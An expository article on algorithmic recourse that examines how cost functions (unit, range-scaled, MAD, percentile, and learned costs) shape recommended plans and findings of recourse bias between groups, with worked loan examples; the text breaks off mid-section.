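# The cost of algorithmic recourse: unit costs, Bradley-Terry comparisons and what cost errors do to findings of bias

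## What recourse is and what its cost is for

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse a computer model's unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, by changing some of the facts the model uses. The term also refers to the research field that looks for such changes. Such models help decide who gets credit, a job interview or insurance. There is often more than one way to turn a refusal into an acceptance, and some ways are much harder than others. Recourse methods therefore give each set of changes a cost, a number that stands in for the effort required, and recommend the set with the lowest cost.

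*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. The lender does not change the model, so the applicant has to make all the effort.

### A refused applicant

Take a hypothetical applicant, Ana, who wants to borrow £10,000. She earns £40,000 a year, has £2,000 in savings and holds five credit cards. The lender's model is a rule that turns these four facts into a decision. Each fact is a feature, and the four together make up her profile. Suppose the model adds one point for every £1,000 of income and two for every £1,000 of savings, then takes away two points for every credit card and two for every £1,000 of the loan. It accepts anyone with 20 points or more. Ana has 40 + 4 − 10 − 20 = 14, and the model refuses her. (Real credit models use more features, and many are too complex for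 anyone to check by hand like this.)

The lender could tell her that with savings of £5,000 she would have got the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the debate about automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. They wrote during a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. They argued that an explanation can be useful without exposing the inner workings of a model. It can help a person to understand a decision, to contest it, or to see what to change to get a better result next time, and this last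 aim is recourse.

They took the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, meaning the smallest change to the facts that brings about the desired outcome. They also warned that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to hear about, because some facts are easier to change than others and people differ in what they can do. Much of the later work on cost is an attempt to account for these differences.

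A recourse plan is a set of feature changes that would turn the refusal into an acceptance, for instance "savings from £2,000 to £5,000". An action is what Ana does to bring those changes about. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* that a person can raise their savings directly, say by selling possessions, or see them rise because their income has gone up. If Ana gets a pay rise of £2,000 and (ignoring tax) saves all of it for a year, her income and savings both rise, her score reaches 42 + 8 − 10 − 20 = 20, and she gets the loan with £4,000 in savings. The plan required £5,000 because it assumed that only her savings would change.

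Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, base their account of the field on the difference between finding a nearby profile that the model would accept and recommending actions. Finding a profile requires only the model, while recommending actions requires knowledge of how the features affect one another, which is much harder to get. They found that most methods address the easier problem.

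Actionability is whether, and how readily, a given person can carry out a recourse plan. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can act on (a bank balance), those that change only as a result of something else (a credit score), and those that cannot change (a birthplace). Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction. Ana can in principle act on all four of her features, so the remaining question is how readily she can carry out a given plan. A cost function has to capture this by giving each plan a number meant to represent the effort it takes.

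### The optimisation problem

With these pieces in place, the search for a recommendation has a short statement:

$$\min_{x'} \ \text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{accept}, \quad x' \in A(x)$$

Here $x$ is Ana's present profile, $x'$ a changed profile, $f$ the model, and $A(x)$ the set of profiles that the method allows her to move to. The problem is to find the profile with the least cost among those that the model accepts and the method allows.

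Wachter and colleagues had an earlier version without the set of allowed changes:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \ \lambda \,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

In this formula, $f$ returns a score and $y'$ is the score the person needs. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the second is a scaled distance between the old profile and the new one. A computer solves the formula repeatedly, with larger and larger values of $\lambda$, until the penalty brings the score close enough to the target. Nothing in the formula stops the search from changing somebody's race, and it did so in the paper's own experiments with law school data.

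The constrained form comes from Ustun and colleagues, who write it in terms of the vector of changes, $a = x' - x$. They call this vector an action; it is a recourse plan in the sense above. If the model would accept none of the profiles allowed for a person, that person has no recourse. Their method can prove this for linear models, which add up weighted features as Ana's lender does.

The cost function has to meet only two conditions: doing nothing must cost nothing, and a larger change must not cost less than a smaller one. These conditions are very weak. A function that makes closing one credit card a hundred times as costly as a £1,000 pay rise satisfies them, and so does a function that reverses the ratio. The lender already has $f$, and common sense and law determine much of $A(x)$, such as the rule that a plan can't require someone to get younger. There is no comparable source for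 the relative costs of changing different features, which determine which plan has the lowest cost.

### Two distances that stand in for cost

Most methods fill the gap with a distance between the two profiles. Two are especially common, and Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, give them in a plain form. The $\ell_0$ distance, or sparsity, is the number of features that a plan changes. The $\ell_1$ distance, or proximity, adds up the sizes of the changes after dividing each by the range $M_i$ of its feature, so that pounds and credit cards end up on a common scale:

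$$\ell_1 = \sum_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{M_i}$$

A change of category, such as from renting a home to owning one, counts as 1.

Suppose the lender's applicants span a range of £100,000 in income, £20,000 in savings, £20,000 in loan amount and 10 in credit cards. If Ana closes one card and asks to borrow £2,000 less, she gains the six points she lacks. This plan changes two features, so its $\ell_0$ distance is 2. Its $\ell_1$ distance is 1/10 + 2,000/20,000 = 0.2. Other plans that gain her exactly six points compare as follows.

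| Recourse plan | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Income from £40,000 to £46,000 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Savings from £2,000 to £5,000 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Loan from £10,000 to £7,000 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Credit cards from 5 to 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Credit cards from 5 to 4, loan from £10,000 to £8,000 | 2 | 0.20 |

The four single-feature plans have the same $\ell_0$ cost, but the pay rise has by far the lowest $\ell_1$ cost of the four, and no mixture of changes has a lower one. Yet Ana could ask for a smaller loan this afternoon, while a 15% pay rise may take her years or never come. The pay rise has a low $\ell_1$ cost because incomes among the lender's applicants vary a great deal. If those incomes had spanned only £30,000, the same rise would have had a cost of 0.20, more than the smaller loan, even though Ana's own circumstances were unchanged.

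The usual fix is a feature weight, a number that multiplies the changes in one feature so that features that are harder to change count for more. A weight of 3 on income would raise the figure for the pay rise to 0.18 and rank it behind both the savings plan and the smaller loan, but whoever sets the weight would have to justify choosing 3.

Even a weighted distance is normally the same in both directions, but effort normally depends on the direction of the change. Karimi and colleagues remark, for example, that spending money is easier than saving it.

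### What researchers use the cost for

Cost is most visibly used to choose what to tell the applicant. Ustun and colleagues propose that a lender send her a list of low-cost plans, which they call a flipset; their hypothetical example includes going from five credit cards to three. Any such list rests on the assumption, which Tominaga and colleagues state openly, that people accept and act on the plan with the smallest change.

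Researchers also use cost to rank recourse methods. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) scored 27 methods on, among other things, $\ell_0$, the number of columns changed, and the Euclidean distance $\ell_2$, the square root of the summed squared changes, which they describe as capturing the overall cost of a recommendation. In their results for a linear model of credit risk, the ranking depends heavily on which measure is used. The method of Wachter and colleagues had the shortest average distance, 0.128, but changed an average of 7.7 of the 20 columns in the data. A method named CoGS changed exactly one column, but its distance was more than twice as long, at 0.331. PROBE, which aims for plans that still work after small deviations, changed all 20 columns and had the second-shortest distance. The benchmark can't show which method's recommendations are easiest for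 an applicant to follow, because neither measure accounts for how hard each column is to change.

Then there is the comparison of groups. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, imagine a lender that tells people from one group to double their net worth and people from another to take an inexpensive course in money management. Both groups have recourse, on very different terms. To measure the difference, they define the recourse of one refused person as the minimum cost of reaching acceptance, and the recourse of a group as the average over its refused members:

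$$r(x) = \min_{f(x') = \text{accept}} \text{cost}(x, x'), \qquad \text{gap} = \left|\, \bar r_A - \bar r_B \,\right|$$

Recourse bias is a difference between groups in the average minimum cost of reversing an unfavourable decision. If three refused women face minimum costs of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14, and three refused men face 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, the averages are 0.10 and 0.05, so the recourse bias against the women is 0.05. This is separate from how often the model refuses each group. Hiding the group from the model does not remove the bias. Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model without gender and found that the cost of recourse could still differ between men and women with similar predicted risk.

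Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared groups by sex, age or length of credit history on five datasets, most of them about credit, using average proximity and sparsity to measure effort. The size of the gaps between groups did not differ significantly across three types of model, and the choice of search program mattered more. A program that points each refused person to the most similar accepted person in the data produced larger gaps than one that builds new profiles by trial and selection, which brought the gaps in both measures close to zero. So part of what an audit reports as bias can come from a search that misses the lowest-cost plan, even if the cost function is right. Cavus and Yardimci's formula also sets the gap to zero whenever the disadvantaged group has the lower cost, whereas Gupta and colleagues count a gap in either direction.

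Some errors in a cost function are harmless. Doubling every cost, for example, doesn't change Ana's best plan, the order of the methods or the direction of any bias. The harmful errors are in the cost of one feature relative to another. If Ana is told to earn £6,000 more, she can see that borrowing less would be simpler and ignore the advice, but nobody can check an average over thousands of refused people in that way.

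### A plan for one person and a summary for many

Group comparisons have also led to methods that summarise recourse for subgroups. Plans for individuals help people once a model is in use, but *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) argues that they are little help to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, who needs an overview. The paper's method, AReS, produces a short list of rules, each of which names a subgroup, a present condition and a change, such as "among women, if savings are below £3,000, then raise them to £5,000".

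A summary has to serve many people with few rules, so it faces a trade-off that individual plans do not, between how many people get accepted and how much each person's change costs. Suppose ten refused applicants fall short of the threshold at Ana's lender by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. The single rule "earn £6,000 more" gets six of them accepted, at an $\ell_1$ cost of 0.06 each. Getting all ten accepted with one rule requires £10,000 more from everyone, at 0.10 each, even from the applicant who lacked one point. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) loosens the trade-off by fixing only the direction of the change and letting its size vary from person to person. All ten then get the loan at an average cost of 0.055.

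The coverage of a plan or set of plans is the share of refused people whose decision it would reverse, which is 60% for the £6,000 rule. Ley and colleagues use the word this way, but others use it differently. Rawal and Lakkaraju count a person as covered when some rule applies to them, and separately count the cases in which following the rule fails. By their count, a £6,000 rule addressed to all ten applicants would cover all ten and be incorrect for four. For Karimi and colleagues, coverage concerns how many people a method finds a plausible alternative profile for, where one exists. Coverage figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

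Whether the output is one plan or a summary, every cost in it depends on a judgement about how hard one feature is to change compared with another. Rawal and Lakkaraju say that even experts would struggle to put precise figures on this, and Budde and colleagues say that such costs are not directly observable. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur (2026) also acknowledge that the cost function is hard to know, and they try to infer costs from the changes that people in similar situations have made in the past.

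## Why the cost of an action is hard to measure

The effort a recourse plan takes depends on what the applicant has to do to carry it out, and the lender's data contain very little information about that.

### Features are not actions

People can change their income only indirectly. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that someone who needs to earn more could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours. These take different amounts of effort, but a cost function based only on income assigns them all the same cost.

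Two ways of raising income may lead to different lending decisions. Suppose a lender looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs for a higher salary resets their length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise improves on both features, so a smaller raise is enough. If the lender's explanation mentions only income, neither applicant knows that staying in the same job helps.

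Barocas and colleagues cite cancelling a credit card as an example of an obvious action, but its cost can still be hard to measure. Suppose one of Ana's five cards carries a balance of £1,000, which she must pay off from her savings before she can close it. She gains two points for closing the card and loses two for the drop in savings, so her score stays at 14. The cost of closing a card depends on how much she owes on it, which is not one of the four features in the lender's model.

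Other costs and benefits have nothing to do with the loan. Someone who was about to move to a job with better health insurance would miss out on it by staying in their current job to build up length of employment. A higher income is useful for much more than getting credit, so an applicant may sensibly choose it over a plan that takes less effort.

### One change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work out what happens to costs when a method ignores the links between features. In their main example, a lender accepts anyone for whom

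$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge 225{,}000$$

An applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and savings of \$25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short of approval. A method that treats the two features as separate will recommend raising the salary to \$100,000 or the savings to \$30,000.

But people in this example save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary adds \$0.30 to savings, and so adds 1 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.5 to the total. The applicant needs a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = \$10,000. With a salary of \$85,000 and savings of \$28,000, the total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, and the lender accepts. Treating the features as separate overstates the required raise by a factor of 2.5.

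Comparing this raise with the plan to add \$5,000 to savings is harder, because it requires a cost function. The paper uses the range-scaled $\ell_1$ distance and reports that the savings plan costs about twice as much. That is true if the range of salaries is four times the range of savings. (The formulas behind the paper's simulated data suggest a little over three times, in which case the savings plan would cost about 1.6 times as much.) If the range of salaries were less than twice the range of savings, the savings plan would cost less than the raise. So a correct causal model is enough to work out how big a raise has to be, but not whether a \$10,000 raise is harder to get than \$5,000 in savings.

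The paper also tests the idea on German credit data, using linear equations fitted to the links between features. One refused applicant is a 32-year-old man who wants to borrow \$1,938 over 24 months. If the links are ignored, the recommended plan is to wait until he is 38. The causal plan is to wait one year and borrow \$800 less, which also shortens the repayment period, and it costs 42% less. For 50 refused people, the plans that ignored links cost on average 39% more than the causal ones under one type of model and 65% more under another. These percentages, too, depend on the $\ell_1$ distance being a fair measure of effort.

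### Time, starting point and luck

In the salary example, the extra \$3,000 in savings takes a year to build up, at 30% of an additional \$10,000 a year. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) objects that causal recourse methods generally treat such effects as immediate. Beretta gives the example of a person who wants a higher salary, in a model where college improves skills and skills raise pay. If college has a large enough effect on skills, the method will recommend it, even though a training course would lead to the higher salary years sooner. Beretta suggests that such methods may be biased towards features at the start of long causal chains, because they count all the later benefits but ignore how long those benefits take to arrive.

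How much waiting matters depends on when the applicant needs the money. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify for credit either by earning \$5,000 more or by staying six more months in the same job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is better. If the person needs credit now and could move to a better-paid job at once, telling them about income may be more useful.

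A slow plan may also stop working before the applicant completes it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows mathematically that trends and uncertainty about the future can invalidate recommendations, even those from methods designed to be robust. Lenders also retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to make lenders honour a counterfactual explanation as a promise, even if the model had since changed. Without such a promise, the applicant risks having to do more.

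The cost of an action also depends on a person's starting point. Beretta compares two people who each need to earn \$700 more a month, one earning \$8,000 a month and the other \$1,200. The raise is about 9% for the first and 58% for the second, but the $\ell_1$ distance is the same for both.

Some cost functions do make large changes disproportionately expensive. In *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026), which deals with candidates competing for selection, the minimum cost is

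$$c = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\,\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the candidate falls below the selection threshold and $w$ holds the weights of the features that the candidate can change. A candidate twice as far below the threshold faces four times the cost. The square is an assumption, based on the intuition that effort grows faster than the change itself, and two candidates with the same shortfall still have the same cost whatever they started with.

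Competition also makes the required effort partly a matter of luck, because how much one candidate has to do depends on what the others do. In another of Beretta's examples, there are ten places and every candidate raises their score by five points, so the same ten people get in.

People also miss their targets. Ana may aim for £5,000 in savings and reach only £4,800 because her boiler broke. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) introduced PROBE, a method that lets users choose how often a plan may fail if they carry it out imprecisely. Lower failure rates generally require costlier plans, so the cost of getting the loan depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to take.

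### People differ

The same action can be much harder for one person than for another, even if they have the same profile, deadline and luck. According to Beretta, the difficulty of changing jobs depends on the local jobs available, transport and caring responsibilities at home. Someone with good relationships at work may find it easier to get a raise, and someone with heirlooms or property to sell may find it easier to build up savings. A lender's data usually don't include any of these circumstances.

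Such differences can affect comparisons between groups. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that an identical recommendation may take much more effort for people in one group than for people in another. A measure that assigns the recommendation the same cost in both groups will then make their burdens look equal when they are not.

Beretta's thesis identifies two problems with existing cost functions, stationarity and universality. (The thesis appeared in October 2026, but the chapter draws on papers from 2023 and 2024.) Stationarity means that the cost function stays fixed after deployment, however people respond to the recommendations. Beretta imagines a credit system that treats getting a degree as easier than changing jobs, but its users keep changing jobs instead. A system that learned from this could correct its weights. Universality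 means that everyone gets the same cost function, which cannot account for circumstances outside the data. Correcting the weights from everybody's choices would fix stationarity but not universality, because someone caring for a parent would still be assigned the same costs as someone with no dependants.

It is also hard to learn costs from people's choices, which are evidence about cost only if the effort of a change can be separated from its reward. In *Follow the Herd*, the cost of a change is proportional to $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a person in a similar situation makes that change next. If 20% of such people change jobs and 2% get a degree, getting a degree is counted as about 2.4 times as costly as changing jobs. This assumes that common changes are easy and rare ones are hard. But people may change jobs because they want a better job, and few people ask for a smaller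 loan than they need, although asking takes almost no effort.

### Knowing enough about one person

A lender could try to find out whether an applicant is ill, has a new baby or is saving to go back to school, which would help it judge whether they can realistically look for a new job. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could get some of this information from social media, and they call the result an autonomy paradox. Explanations should give people more control over their lives, but tailoring them this closely takes away privacy, which is part of autonomy. A lender with access to people's friendships might also start to use them in credit decisions, which would give people a reason to change or hide their friends.

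They do not conclude that sharing private information is always a loss. People tell their lawyers very private things, and few would say this makes them less autonomous. But a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest, while a lender generally has no such duty to an applicant.

Asking people what they can change, and how hard it would be, is less intrusive. Budde and colleagues propose that applicants mark the features they cannot change, and rank or score the others by difficulty, before the search for a plan begins. Several methods use such answers to fit a cost function to one person. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state all the constraints that matter, and Budde and colleagues treat the resulting cost as a stand-in for the true effort.

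Beretta's own proposal, a tool called Feature Space Navigator, has no cost function. It gives the applicant a slider for each feature, coloured to show how the model's score would change. Applicants try out combinations until they find one they think they can manage. The thesis demonstrates the tool on two datasets but has no user study, and Beretta concedes that the sliders can produce combinations of features that make no sense in practice. Lenders may also object to the tool, since Barocas and colleagues warn that letting people explore a model freely can eventually reveal the whole of it.

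### Why the GLOBE-CE authors call actionability unsolved

Ley and colleagues do not try to estimate costs in GLOBE-CE, for much the same reasons. They write that the costs of actions could vary with time, depend on one another, involve an unknown amount of randomness and depend on many facts about the individual. Even if all of that could be modelled, perfectly reflecting a person's struggle might require "an improper breach of said user's privacy". They conclude that actionability "remains, to all intents and purposes, an unsolved problem", so they use unit costs, which count one point for each change of category or step between bins.

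The GLOBE-CE paper argues that the cost of an action would be difficult to measure, but it reports no experiment on how far unit costs are from real effort. An appendix adds that the problem could affect the reliability of comparisons between groups. This is a large concession, because detecting recourse bias is one of the main uses the paper proposes for GLOBE-CE. The paper also argues that a summary of recourse is reliable if it has maximum coverage and minimum cost. Meeting this standard prevents errors from a poor search, such as those Cavus and Yardimci found, but it does not help if the cost function is wrong, because even a perfect search will then find the plan with the lowest cost by the wrong measure.

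### Whether a person can do it, and how hard it is

The word "actionability" covers both whether a person can make a change at all and how difficult the change would be. Budde and colleagues call the corresponding limits hard and soft constraints.

A large feature weight can't replace a hard constraint. Suppose Ana's employer has frozen pay and she has no prospect of another job. If the lender gives income a weight of 100, the search will avoid recommending a raise as long as there is a lower-cost option, but it will recommend one if her other options run out. The raise would need an infinite cost to be ruled out.

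Budde and colleagues measured how much hard constraints matter, using artificial loan data modelled on real German credit records. They let each applicant change only a random selection of four features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration), then searched for the lowest-cost plan that would lead to a realistic profile. The search used complete information about how the features affected one another.

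| Features each person can change | Share of people with a plan | Average cost of the plans found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

With one feature instead of two, far fewer people have a plan, but the average cost is practically unchanged because it leaves out everyone for whom the search found no plan. This omission can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose three people in one group face minimum costs of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12, while in another group two people face 0.05 and 0.07 and the third has no plan. The averages are 0.08 and 0.06, so the group in which everyone has recourse appears worse off.

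Asking people only how hard each change would be does not solve this. When Budde and colleagues gave the same search a randomly drawn difficulty ranking for each person, it still recommended that between 39% and 49% of people change the feature ranked hardest for them, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. Such advice may still be the best available if the feature is merely hard to change, but it is useless if the feature cannot be changed. Because the rankings were random, the figures do not show how often real applicants would get such advice.

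In a further simulation, they assigned each person a race at random, so it was unrelated to income, savings or any other feature. Race affected only which two of the four features a person was likely to be able to change. The cost of recourse still differed between racial groups, and the differences most affected non-white women, who were already at a disadvantage because of their gender. An auditor who assumed everyone could change all four features would have missed the racial differences.

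## Costs taken from the data: the percentile costs of Ustun, Spangher and Liu

After a method rules out the changes that a person cannot make, it still needs a cost for each remaining change. Several methods derive these costs from the data a lender has on thousands of people, so the lender does not have to ask anyone how hard a change would be.

### Scaling changes by the typical spread

Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find the MAD of income, take the median income, work out how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those gaps. In symbols, with $X_{j,k}$ for person $j$'s value of feature $k$:

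$$\text{MAD}_k = \text{median}_j \left|\, X_{j,k} - \text{median}_l\, X_{l,k} \right|, \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose seven applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £200,000. The median is £35,000 and the MAD is £10,000, so Ana's £6,000 pay rise costs 0.6. If the top earner made only £60,000, the MAD and the cost would stay the same, but the cost under the range-scaled distance would increase from 0.03 to 0.15.

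The scaling also stops the choice of units from deciding the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an unscaled squared distance, the search raised the grade average to an impossible 8.4 and the exam score only to 20.6, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores. With the MAD distance, the search left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

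The formula fails for many yes-or-no features. For example, if more than half of the applicants have no guarantor, the MAD of that feature is zero, and calculating the cost of finding a guarantor means dividing by zero.

Wachter and colleagues called the distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. Like the range-scaled distance, it gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely between applicants. This treats differences between people as evidence of how easily one person can change, but applicants' ages also vary widely and nobody can choose a different age.

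### Two costs based on percentiles

Ustun and colleagues replace the size of a change with the number of people it moves someone past. Let $Q_j(v)$ be the share of the target population, the people on whom the lender will use the model, whose value of feature $j$ is $v$ or lower. The maximum percentile shift is the largest move that a plan requires in any one feature:

$$\text{cost}_{\max} = \max_j \left|\, Q_j(x'_j) - Q_j(x_j) \right|$$

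If a person's minimum cost is 0.25, every plan available to them moves at least one feature by 25 percentile points or more. A plan that moves five features by 25 points costs no more than a plan that moves only one feature by that much.

The total log-percentile shift adds up the features and makes moves near the top more expensive. The paper prints the ratio inside the logarithm the other way up, which gives upward moves a negative cost and so breaks the paper's own rule that costs cannot be negative. With the ratio inverted, the formula is:

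$$\text{cost}_{\log} = \sum_j \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x_j)}{1 - Q_j(x'_j)}$$

The fraction compares the share of people above the applicant before and after the change. Each halving of that share costs 0.69, whether the applicant goes from the 50th percentile to the 75th or from the 90th to the 95th.

The two rules can disagree about Ana. Suppose her pay rise would take her from the 50th to the 60th percentile of income. Suppose also that most applicants have almost no savings, so that raising her savings from £2,000 to £5,000 would take her from the 90th to the 95th percentile. The savings plan has the lower maximum shift, at 5 points compared with 10 for the pay rise. But its log cost is log(0.1/0.05) = 0.69, about three times that of the pay rise, which is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22.

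Inverting the ratio creates a new problem, because downward moves, such as asking for a smaller loan, now have a negative cost. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) avoids this with a symmetric version, which takes absolute values and adds a matching term for the share of people below:

$$\text{cost}_{\text{sym}} = \sum_j \left| \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x'_j)}{1 - Q_j(x_j)} \right| + \left| \log \frac{Q_j(x'_j)}{Q_j(x_j)} \right|$$

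The extra term changes more than the sign.

| Move in one feature | Percentile shift | Log cost | Symmetric log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 15th percentile | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 50th to 55th | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50th to 60th | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 90th to 95th | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Of these moves, climbing from the 5th percentile to the 15th has one of the lowest costs under the log cost and by far the highest under the symmetric version. People at the same very low income percentile may be ill, unable to find work, or students about to start well-paid jobs.

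Yes-or-no features also cause problems. If 5% of applicants have a guarantor and 60% have a telephone, going from "no" to "yes" is a shift of 5 percentile points for the guarantor and 60 for the telephone. The maximum percentile shift therefore assigns a lower cost to gaining a rare attribute than a common one. The log cost of either change is infinite, because nobody is above "yes" and the formula divides by zero. The paper's lists of recommendations include such changes, so its software must handle them in a way that the formula doesn't show.

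Ustun and colleagues propose the maximum shift for auditing a model and the log cost for choosing what to tell applicants. An auditor would therefore record Ana's cost as 0.05, the maximum shift for the savings plan, but the lender would list the pay rise first in its letter to her. Both rules assume that moving up one percentile is equally hard for income and savings, unless an expert supplies feature weights.

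The audits are more reliable when they compare two models on the same people with the same cost function. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. The median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A gap that large is good evidence that leaving young people out of the training data made recourse worse for them, even if the figures are poor measures of effort.

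The same experiment also produced absurd advice. The changes suggested to a 28-year-old refused by the first model included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model had learned to score applicants higher for such late payments, and neither percentile cost accounts for whether a change is sensible.

### The comparison of men and women

Ustun and colleagues found that the cost of recourse can differ by gender, even under a model that does not use gender. They used German credit data on 1,000 people with 26 features, and compared men and women who had the same actual outcome (good or bad customer) and similar predicted risk. This controls for the possibility that one group has higher costs only because its members are further from approval.

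Ustun, Spangher and Liu chart the distributions of cost, but the text doesn't give the size of the gap or test whether chance could explain it. They also show plans for a matched man and woman who were both in fact good customers. One of the woman's plans is to cut her loan from \$7,432 to \$912, repay it in 7 months instead of 36, and get a telephone. A similar plan for the man is to cut his loan from \$15,857 to \$3,684, repay it in 21 months instead of 36, and get a telephone. His cut is larger in dollars, about \$12,200 against \$6,500, but hers is a larger share of the loan, 88% against 77%, so which plan is easier depends on how the cost function treats loan size.

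The data also leaves doubt about who was male or female. In the original coding at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a single variable combines sex with marital status. R Documentation's *german* reports that Groemping proposed corrections in 2019. Sex cannot be recovered from that variable, according to the notes to the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit*. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of a gap between men and women.

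### Costs learned from what people do

A percentile describes where people stand, but a lender might learn more from how their profiles change over time. Madaan and Bedathur's method, DDAR, uses the $-\log p$ cost, which is low for changes that people in a similar situation often make. To estimate the probability $p$, they train a diffusion model on records of these changes. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. When the model generates a new profile for a refused applicant, DDAR steers each step towards a profile that the lender would accept.

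They tested DDAR on simulated histories. Two datasets, about loans and graduate admissions, are entirely synthetic. The third, Adult Income++, starts from real profiles and simulates how they change. The costs used for scoring were also synthetic. Experts wrote a separate cost function for each dataset, and none of the methods had access to these functions.

| Dataset | Average cost, DDAR | Lowest average cost among four other methods |
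|---|---|---|
| LoanSynth | 1.25 | 68.51 |
| GradSynth | 10.84 | 87.23 |
| Adult Income++ | 3.17 | 49.99 |

Penalties account for much of these enormous gaps. The admissions function adds 100 points for each forbidden change, such as a different sex or different past grades. The other methods often made such changes because they had no list of fixed features. Ustun and colleagues' method, which accepts such a list, was not in the comparison. The loan function, as printed, adds 100 points if a person's age stays the same.

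The rest of the scoring is a crude measure of effort. The loan function adds one point for each year of waiting and one for a change of lifestyle, but nothing for a new job or higher savings. In one example, DDAR's plan for a 29-year-old software developer is a profile one year older, with the bank balance up from about 83,000 to 127,000 and the credit score up from 629 to 776. The function scores this as 1, for the year. In another, a graduate applicant goes from no recommendation letters to six, which scores 0. DDAR clearly learned how the simulated people tend to change, which helps to avoid impossible advice. The tests cannot establish whether $-\log p$ follows real effort, because they use simulated people and so involve no real effort.

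DDAR's probability also covers the entire next profile, including changes people don't choose. The simulated borrowers' body weight drifts at random each year, so a plan that includes an unusual change in weight counts as more costly.

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, learn from whether people succeed at the changes they attempt. In their simulation, candidates compete repeatedly for a fixed number of places, and a refused candidate gets a recommendation meant to stay valid for a set number of rounds. Each feature $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$ between 0 and 1, and the chance of completing a recommended change is:

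$$p = 1 - \exp\left(-\beta\,\frac{a_i}{d_i}\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{|x'_i - x_i|\; x'_i} - 1$$

Features run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how easy changes are overall. Large changes and high targets make $a_i$ small, which lowers the chance of success. The program initially sets every difficulty estimate to 0.5 and updates it after each attempt. If the first recommendation is to raise a feature from 0.5 to 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the formula predicts a 46% chance of success. The estimated difficulty rises to 0.64 if the candidate fails and falls to 0.33 if they succeed. Later attempts change it less. The cost of a plan is the sum of the changes, each multiplied by the feature's estimated difficulty, so the estimates act as feature weights.

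Ceccon and colleagues set the true difficulties of ten features, at values from 0.10 to 0.91. The estimates were very close, with errors totalling about 0.03 across all ten. Under the true difficulties, the recommended plans had an average cost of 0.059, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for three standard methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues and Ustun and colleagues. The result is encouraging for the learning procedure, but the program was given the formula linking difficulty to success, which a real lender would have to guess.

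The advantage was smaller in the full competition. In an easier setting, where about 95% of those who completed a plan got a place, 71% of refused candidates completed the plan and came back, compared with 63% when Ustun and colleagues' method chose the changes. With starting profiles drawn from German credit data, the figures were 40% and 36%, a difference within the reported margins of error. That test also used simulated responses to the advice.

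### Whether rare changes are hard

An observed change normally requires that someone tries to make it and succeeds, so its probability is the product of two others:

$$p(\text{change}) = p(\text{try}) \times p(\text{succeed} \mid \text{try})$$

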